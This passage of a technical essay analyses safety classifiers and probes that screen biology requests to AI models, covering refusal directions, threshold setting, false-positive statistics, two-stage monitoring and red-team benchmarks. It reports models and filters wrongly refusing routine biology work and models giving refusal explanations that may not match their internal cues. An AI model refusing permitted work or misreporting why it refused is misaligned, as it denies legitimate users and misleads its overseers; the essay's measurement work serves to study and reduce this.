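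A competing argument is that the refusal direction mainly tracks register, the kind of sentence a text uses, rather than danger. Refusals tend to be statements about what the model can't do, while helpful answers often give instructions, so a direction built by comparing the two could easily pick up this difference. Collections of harmful prompts also contain many commands, such as "Write a guide to...", so a direction built from prompts might separate commands from descriptions. Researchers can test this by writing about a harmless topic and a dangerous one in both forms, for example "Write a guide to making candles" and "Candles are made by melting wax". If changing the sentence form moves the activations further than changing the topic, register is the stronger signal.

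The two views conflict less than they seem to. Zhao and colleagues also doubt that the refusal direction represents danger, and claim only that a separate harmfulness direction does. Register could still have influenced their evidence. They tested wrongly refused prompts from XSTest, which consists largely of questions, while many of the harmful prompts were commands. A direction that partly tracked register might have placed the XSTest prompts on the harmless side because they were phrased as questions. Register is a weaker explanation for why pushing along the harmfulness direction changed the model's answer about harm.

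Each view has different consequences for a probe trained with near negatives:

| If the activations mainly contain | Near negatives should | The developer should also |
|---|---|---|
| A separate signal for harm | Direct the probe to that signal | Read activations at the end of the request |
| A strong signal for register | Match the positives in sentence type | Include questions, commands and statements in both classes |

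If the first view is right, near negatives only have to make the probe use information that the model already has. Zhao and colleagues built a simple classifier from the harmfulness signal using 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples. It accepted between 78.5% and 100% of the XSTest prompts that the models had wrongly refused, while Llama Guard 3, a separate safety model, accepted between 50% and 84.4% of them. Yet Wang and colleagues' probes wrongly flagged many of XSTest's safe prompts. The position of the activations may explain part of the difference, so a developer should compare several positions before concluding that a probe needs more data.

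The first view is also another reason not to take labels from the guarded model's own refusals.

If register is a stronger signal than subject matter, benign examples on subjects close to the harmful ones can still do harm when they are phrased differently. If the negatives are textbook questions and the positives are commands, the probe would learn to refuse commands. Both signals may well be present in the same activations, in which case the training examples determine which one the probe uses. Matching the sentence types takes little work, so a developer can do it before knowing which signal is stronger.

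Results from one model may not apply to another. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) tested which internal information affects refusal in four open models. In OLMo-3, refusal depended on a narrow harm signal and little on the model's broader moral judgement. In Llama, it depended on broad moral content, and the result for Qwen was unclear. The main causal experiment used only OLMo-3 and 42 pairs of requests. Still, a developer who changes the guarded model should repeat the diagnostic tests as well as retrain the probe.

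Zhao and colleagues found that the harmfulness direction varied between categories of risk, so training a probe on examples about fraud or violence may help it little with biology. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) reports that refusals of harmful requests share one direction across tasks, while wrongful refusals differ from task to task. If the near negatives are all requests for explanations, the classifier might therefore still refuse harmless requests to translate a paper or analyse data.

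Making a model more likely to refuse is no substitute for these benign examples. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that steering a model along any of several refusal directions increased refusals of both harmful and harmless prompts.

### Asking the model for its rule

The guarded model or a fine-tuned classifier can write a convincing but incorrect explanation for a refusal. The explanation might be that the request mentions a dangerous pathogen, when the real trigger was the request's length or its answer options. A probe can't provide an explanation because it only produces a score.

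The work by Zhao and colleagues gives a reason for doubt, because if a model can represent a request as harmless and still refuse it, its verdict on harm may not explain the refusal. They also cite an earlier study by Azaria and Mitchell, who found that a probe on a model's activations judged whether statements were true more reliably than the model's own answers did. Neither result directly tests explanations of refusals, but both show that what a model writes can differ from its internal representations.

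A model's written reasoning can affect its decision. Reblitz-Richardson found that in GPT-OSS, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, the reasoning could lead the model to refuse or to comply. Even then, the reasoning may leave out the cue that prompted it.

A developer can test a model's explanation for a refusal. If the model attributes the refusal to the name of a pathogen, the developer can change only the name, to "a bacterium", and resend the request. If the model still refuses, the name was not necessary for the refusal, and the developer might next change the format or the technical wording.

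## Measuring wrongful refusals and setting the threshold

After correcting a classifier's shortcuts, a developer still has to choose a threshold, and needs to know how many harmless requests each threshold would refuse. The developer needs to measure this separately for each type of question, because the overall rate can be low even when the classifier often refuses harmless biology questions.

Suppose a service receives a million messages, of which 20,000 are harmless biology questions. If a classifier refuses 30% of those questions and no other messages, it blocks 6,000 requests, but its overall false-positive rate is only 0.6%. The table breaks down this invented example by question type.

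| Harmless messages | Number | Refused | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other subjects | 980,000 | 0 | 0% |
| School biology | 11,000 | 1,100 | 10% |
| Expert biology | 6,000 | 3,900 | 65% |
| Biology questions that sound alarming | 3,000 | 1,000 | 33% |
| **All** | **1,000,000** | **6,000** | **0.6%** |

The separate rates show the developer where to add near negatives. Here, expert biology needs them most.

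A published overall refusal rate sets only a loose limit on the refusal rate for biology. Anthropic's newer classifiers flagged 0.05% of traffic, or 500 requests in a million. If all 500 were harmless biology questions and biology made up 2% of traffic, the classifiers would have refused 2.5% of biology requests. If biology made up only 0.2% of traffic, they could have refused 25% of biology requests.

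Weidener and colleagues note that AI companies now compete on how rarely their models refuse harmless requests. They say no shared evidence supports the companies' claims about refusal rates on scientific tasks.

### How many questions a claim needs

A test with no refusals doesn't show that the false-positive rate is zero. If the true rate is f, the chance that a classifier answers all of n unrelated harmless questions is (1 − f)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect result is the one that makes this chance 5%:

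upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The unsigned June test of Fable 5 had no refusals among its 15 philosophy questions, but that result alone can't rule out a refusal rate of up to about 18%, the limit for 15 questions. For larger tests with no refusals, the limit is close to 3/n, where n is the number of questions.

| To show that the rate is below | Questions needed with no refusals | Questions needed with one refusal |
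|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 | about 4,740 |

Few biology benchmarks are large enough for the last row. MMLU has 720 questions across virology, medical genetics, and high-school and college biology, so zero wrongful refusals on all of them would show only that the rate is below about 0.4%.

Marshall and colleagues sent each of BioTIER's 144 harmless prompts to every model ten times. The 1,440 answers from each model show how consistently it treats each prompt, but they cover only 144 prompts, so a model that answered every time could still have a true refusal rate of up to 2.1% on similar questions.

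Comparing two versions of a classifier can take even more questions. A developer needs about 1,100 questions per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the wrongful refusal rate from 4% to 2%. Sending both versions the same questions usually reduces that number, because differences between questions then matter less.

Recall estimates need the same caution, and test sets of hazardous requests are usually smaller. A classifier that catches all 46 hazardous requests in a test might still miss 6% of similar requests.

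### Recall when false positives must be rare

A classifier's recall changes with its threshold, so researchers often summarise its performance with AUROC, which the previous section called AUC. AUROC is the area under a curve that plots recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold changes.

AUROC gives equal weight to every false-positive rate from 0% to 100%, although nobody would deploy a classifier that refuses half of all harmless requests. Rates below 1% make up only a hundredth of the curve's width. If one classifier has 90% recall throughout that range and another has 30%, but their curves are identical everywhere else, their AUROCs differ by only 0.006.

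One solution is to report recall at a fixed low false-positive rate, such as 1%. Another is log-space AUROC, which He and colleagues calculate for false-positive rates from 0.1% to 10%. It gives the range from 0.1% to 1% the same weight as the range from 1% to 10%. Scaled so that a perfect classifier scores 1, it is

log-space AUROC = ½ ∫ recall d(log₁₀ FPR), from FPR = 0.001 to 0.1

where FPR is the false-positive rate. The two classifiers in the example would differ by 0.30 on this measure. He and colleagues prefer it to recall at a single rate, which is often too sensitive to noise.

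Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, compared a new probe with four available safety classifiers on the same general collection of harmful and harmless prompts:

| Classifier | AUROC | Recall at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 0.998 | 99.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.994 | 93.2% |
| Llorente-Saguer's probe | 0.982 | 79.7% |
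| Latent Guard | 0.959 | 57.6% |
| ShieldGemma | 0.939 | 30.4% |

ShieldGemma, a 9-billion-parameter classifier from Google, has a respectable-looking AUROC but misses about 70% of harmful prompts at this false-positive rate. AUROC ranks the five classifiers correctly here but understates the differences between them.

ShieldGemma's recall also depended heavily on which harmless prompts were in the test. When these were general instructions from Alpaca, it caught 80% to 95% of the prompts in each harmful collection. When they were XSTest's alarming but harmless prompts, the threshold had to be much higher to avoid refusing them, so it caught 14.5% to 30.5%. Recall at a low false-positive rate therefore means little unless the developer also reports which harmless prompts were in the test.

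Even the form of the prompts can inflate these scores. Llorente-Saguer found that harmful prompts from AdvBench ended with a full stop, while Alpaca's generally did not. Before he removed the final punctuation, a classifier using only that punctuation could separate the two collections with an AUROC above 0.99.

His test had only 750 harmless prompts, so a 1% false-positive rate is seven or eight prompts. A few unusual prompts could therefore move the threshold and so change the recall. The gap between ShieldGemma and WildGuard is far too large to be explained this way, but smaller differences could be.

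### Choosing the threshold

A developer sets the threshold by scoring harmless requests that the classifier has never seen and choosing the score that only the permitted share of them exceed. The developer then measures recall at that threshold on a separate set of hazardous requests. *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes setting thresholds so that classifiers refused 0.1% of the chats in WildChat. This controls the refusal rate for general conversation, but it could allow a much higher rate for biology. A developer can instead set a limit for each type of question and use the lowest threshold that meets every limit.

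The sample used to set the threshold should resemble real traffic, and so should some of the training data. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) describes a classifier whose only harmless training examples were 450 safe requests containing alarming words. It scored 7% to 11% of ordinary WildChat prompts near 1. Letting those prompts through required raising the threshold to 0.9995, which reduced recall to 40%. Adding ordinary harmless requests to the training data fixed this. A biology classifier trained with only near negatives could have the same problem.

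In an earlier version of that experiment, the harmless training prompts came from the OpenAssistant collection, while the threshold still came from WildChat. Every resulting classifier needed a threshold above 0.99, and one did worse than before the additional training.

A score of 0.9 also doesn't mean that a request has a 90% chance of being hazardous. That would be true only if hazardous requests were as common in real traffic as in the training set. For a classifier trained on equal numbers of hazardous and harmless biology requests, and whose scores behave like probabilities in training,

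odds of hazard in real traffic = score / (1 − score) × (hazardous requests / harmless requests)

Suppose the million messages include 100 hazardous biology requests besides the 20,000 harmless ones, a ratio of 1 to 200. A score of 0.9 then gives odds of 9 to 200 that a request is hazardous, or about 22 harmless requests for every hazardous one. At a score of 0.5 there are 200, and at 0.99 about two.

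A developer who sets the threshold at 0.9 is therefore judging that missing one hazardous request is about as bad as wrongly refusing 22 people. Someone who thinks a single answer could contribute to a pandemic might accept 200 or more wrongful refusals to prevent one miss. But most hazardous requests would not lead to a weapon even if the model answered them, which makes each miss less harmful on average. Benchmarks can't determine how to weigh these harms, but the calculation makes the developer's choice explicit. Its reliability depends on the estimate of how common hazardous requests are, which is usually rough.

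### Biology tests from 2026

*BioSecBench-Refusal* tests AI agents on research tasks that usually come with data files. Fourteen specialists wrote its 61 routine tasks and 46 red-team tasks. The routine tasks come from published research. One involves designing molecules that bind to a cobra toxin, much as antivenom developers do. The red-team tasks resemble ordinary research but conceal a hazard, often in the attached data.

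The researchers tested 16 configurations, each combining a model with a program for running it, and ran every task three times. The configurations refused between 7% and 74% of routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of red-team tasks. Nearly all refused routine tasks more often than red-team tasks. Most refusals came from a filter outside the model. For OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the filter blocked 40% of routine tasks, while the model itself declined only 4%.

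These results are strong evidence that the safeguards respond to vocabulary, but they don't show how often the safeguards fail in normal use. The specialists deliberately kept alarming words out of the red-team tasks, while the routine tasks contain many of them. A classifier that relies on these words will therefore do worse on this benchmark than on ordinary traffic, where many hazardous requests are probably less well disguised. The routine tasks also include dual-use research, and the paper says that an ideal agent might reasonably refuse some of them, so the 74% refusal rate measures how strict the safeguards are, and only some of those refusals are errors.

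Refusal rates on the two kinds of task were closely correlated across configurations (r = 0.91). The researchers take this as a sign that surface text triggers both kinds of refusal. The same correlation would appear if some configurations had lower thresholds than others, so it adds little to the evidence from the refusal rates themselves.

LatchBio, which ran the benchmark with American Wetware, sells software to biologists and has a commercial interest in models that do routine biology. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* says that current safeguards disrupt legitimate work and quotes an American Wetware researcher about his daily frustration with them. The numbers may still be right, but only two of the 107 tasks are public, so outsiders can't easily check whether the others are fair. Withholding the hazardous tasks is sensible, though nearly all the routine ones are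 private too.

The company later tested six openly available safety classifiers on 33 of the red-team tasks and 40 of the routine ones, with the data files pasted into the prompt. LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation* reports these rates for four of them:

| Classifier | Red-team tasks flagged | Routine tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 76% | 55% |
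| gpt-oss-safeguard | 24% | 28% |
| Shieldstral, strictest threshold reported | 24% | more than 50% |
| Nemotron | 9% | 12% |

The other two, Qwen3Guard and WildGuard, refused 35% and 28% of routine tasks. WildGuard had caught nearly every harmful prompt in Llorente-Saguer's test at a false-positive rate of 1%, so a good result on general harm is weak evidence of how a classifier will handle biology.

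These classifiers most often refused routine tasks that named a recognisable disease or hazard, such as malaria, *Salmonella* or meningitis. LatchBio suspects that the names triggered the refusals. Llama Guard 4's labels fit this explanation, since it applied its category for weapons of mass destruction 34 times to routine tasks and only three times to red-team ones. Swapping the organism named in a task would test the explanation directly.

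Shieldstral, a classifier from Mistral, was not useful on these tasks. Its average score was 0.072 for routine tasks and 0.005 for red-team tasks, and its AUC was 0.41, where 0.5 is chance. LatchBio also claims that Shieldstral ranks requests backwards, but the test doesn't show this, because with so few tasks random guessing would fairly often produce an AUC of 0.41 or lower.

The comparison puts all six classifiers at a disadvantage. Most were built for general safety, and only Llama Guard 4's list of covered harms explicitly includes biological weapons. Long genetic sequences are also unusual input for them, and WildGuard sometimes responded with repetitive nonsense. The post also has at least one inconsistency, since it gives Nemotron's overall accuracy as about 28% but the rates in the table imply about 52%.

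BioTIER reports much lower rates of wrongful refusal. Marshall and colleagues tested 52 models on its 542 prompts, and three language models voted on whether each answer contained what the user had asked for. Most models answered more than 98% of the harmless prompts. The main exceptions were Claude models, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 refusing 23.7% and Claude Opus 4.7 refusing 21.3%. Their refusals were concentrated among harmless questions on topics close to the hazard, such as virology or biosafety.

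On the prompts that a public chatbot should refuse, recall ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4% for Sonnet 4.6. One topic, which the researchers left unnamed for safety, accounted for 42% to 45% of the prompts that the four strictest models wrongly answered. Evaluations therefore need to break down both recall and the false-positive rate by topic.

The type of question probably explains much of the difference between the benchmarks. BioTIER's harmless prompts are mostly short and conceptual, while *BioSecBench-Refusal* and Weidener and colleagues' benchmark ask for practical research work. GPT-5.5 answered about 98% or more of BioTIER's harmless prompts, but it and its filter together refused 44% of the routine tasks in *BioSecBench-Refusal*. Kimi K2.6 did as well on BioTIER but refused 91.5% of Weidener and colleagues' harmless protein-design requests. The benchmarks also differ in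 their settings and in how they count refusals, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable. But a developer who tested only conceptual questions could easily miss the refusals that professional biologists complain about.

A single combined score can also hide the problem. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which uses BioTIER to test a new model, gives the model one point each time it refuses or answers as it should. Since 398 of the 542 prompts call for refusal, a model that refused everything would average 73%. The report cautions that a high refusal rate doesn't measure the harm to people with legitimate questions. LatchBio's *Analyzing Grok 4.6 Safeguards* ranks Grok 4.6 as the best model LatchBio has tested, based on a weighted sum of red-team refusals and completed routine tasks. Different weights could produce a different winner, so readers need both rates.

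Results also go out of date quickly. Marshall and colleagues retested four models in July 2026, weeks after their first tests:

| Model | Recall in the first test | Recall in July |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% |

Refusals of harmless prompts changed by no more than about two percentage points in any of these models. Almost all of Gemini's refusals in July came from outside the model, and none had before, so Google had probably added a filter. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* cites Gemini as evidence that a company can make a model safer without making it refuse more harmless requests. That is encouraging, but BioTIER's harmless prompts might not reveal new refusals of practical laboratory work. SecureBio received some of its development funding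 from AI companies, which it says had no part in the research.

### Sending uncertain requests to a stronger classifier

A classifier can pass the requests it flags to a more capable classifier for a final decision, instead of refusing them itself. The first stage, which uses little compute, can then flag requests by subject without harming users, because a request about biology is only checked more closely.

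In the example of a million messages, suppose a topic detector sends all 20,000 harmless biology requests and 99 of the 100 hazardous ones to the second stage. If the second stage refuses 1% of the harmless requests and 95% of the hazardous ones, the system wrongly refuses 200 requests and catches 94 hazardous ones. The topic detector alone would have refused all 20,000 harmless requests. Only about 2% of messages go through the second stage, which takes more compute.

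The two stages need different training data. Distant negatives may be enough for a topic detector, so a developer could train it on WMDP-Bio and a random sample of MMLU. The second stage receives mostly biology questions, so it needs near negatives, because adding it achieves nothing if it has also learned to refuse biology in general.

The first stage limits recall, since the second can't catch a request it never receives. A topic detector might miss a hazard hidden in a data file if the message around it doesn't mention biology. The threshold for escalation should therefore be low.

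According to *Constitutional Classifiers++*, OpenAI's system starts with a fast classifier that checks whether the content is about biology and uses a more expensive one only when necessary. Anthropic's first stage, a probe, looks for attempts to get past the safeguards instead of for a topic. For exchanges that the probe sends on, the final score combines both stages:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

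These are the raw scores, before applying the function σ. Keeping the probe's score in the final decision helps because the probe and the separate classifier tend to make different mistakes.

In the month-long test on real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, and the system flagged fewer than 1% of those. A probe used alone at the same threshold would have refused all 5.5%.

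The cost of such a system is roughly

cost per request = first-stage cost + share escalated × second-stage cost

An earlier version used a first-stage classifier that needed about a third as much compute as the second and escalated about 10% of traffic. The formula gives 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43 of the compute needed to run the larger classifier on everything. The first stage accounts for about 77% of that total, which matches the figure *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports. Replacing the first stage with a probe removes most of that stage's compute.

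The final system needed 3.5% as much extra computation as Anthropic's older classifiers. Anthropic estimates that it adds about 1% to the cost of running Claude, compared with 23.7% for the original system. It refused slightly more traffic than the earlier two-stage version (0.050% compared with 0.036%), but testers found fewer serious weaknesses per attempt.

A second stage doesn't always help. *CT0* (2026), a report on a cybersecurity model, describes a system that escalates only requests with a first-stage score between 0.3 and 0.7. Its test used 2,000 harmful requests and 210 harmless ones written to resemble them.

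| System | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| First stage, threshold 0.3 | 88.9% | 6.7% |
| First stage, threshold 0.2 | 95.5% | 16.2% |
| Both stages | 94.4% | 14.8% |

Adding the second stage had almost the same effect as lowering the first stage's threshold to 0.2, but required running a slower model on 34% of requests. The false-positive rates differed by 1.4 percentage points, which is only three harmless requests. The second-stage model wrongly flagged about 14% of the harmless requests when used alone, so it could do little to correct the first stage's mistakes. Before adopting a two-stage system, a developer should compare it with simply changing the threshold.

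A reasoning model could in principle make a better second stage, because it can examine a data file instead of reacting to the words around it. *BioSecBench-Refusal* includes a version in which agents judge whether a task is acceptable instead of performing it. GPT-5.5 and Grok models correctly refused 14.5% to 19.6% of red-team tasks, which conceal their hazards, compared with 13% when asked to do the work. The researchers call their estimates of this benefit preliminary. Reasoning has not made refusals precise so far. The outside filter blocked 40% of routine tasks before GPT-5.5 could judge them, and GPT-5.5 refused another 20%, a third of those it saw.

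### Verified access for professionals

Some questions are acceptable from a vaccine laboratory but not from an anonymous user, and no classifier can tell from the text alone who is asking. Marshall and colleagues would therefore open dual-use topics to verified scientists whose institutions oversee them.

OpenAI already runs several programmes of this kind. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* offers selected institutions a less restricted service and acknowledges that the standard safeguards can cause legitimate researchers considerable difficulty. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* invites organisations to apply for access to its main models by describing themselves and their intended work. GPT-Rosalind, a more specialised biology model, is available only to approved customers. According to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research*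 (2026), these customers must have strong security and governance controls and do legitimate research that could improve human health. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* extends access, at OpenAI's expense, to trusted developers of defences against biological threats.

Verification also changes which threshold makes sense. Suppose hazardous requests are ten times rarer among verified scientists than among the public, or one for every 2,000 harmless biology requests. At a score of 0.99, there would be about 20 harmless requests for every hazardous one, nearly the same ratio as for the public at 0.9. A developer who accepts that ratio for the public could raise the threshold to about 0.99 for verified users. The developer should report refusal rates for verified users separately, because a low rate for them could otherwise hide a high one for everyone else.

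A dangerous person could get through the checks. Marshall and colleagues point out that users can share their credentials, that oversight varies between institutions, and that confirming someone's identity doesn't reveal their intentions. An approved account is also worth more to an attacker than an ordinary one, so a developer still needs to run a classifier for verified users and monitor how they use the model to some extent.

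Verification does little for people outside research organisations. A student revising for an exam or a patient trying to understand a genetic test can't reasonably apply as an institution and shouldn't have to. Whether their questions get answered depends on how well the public classifier recognises harmless biology.
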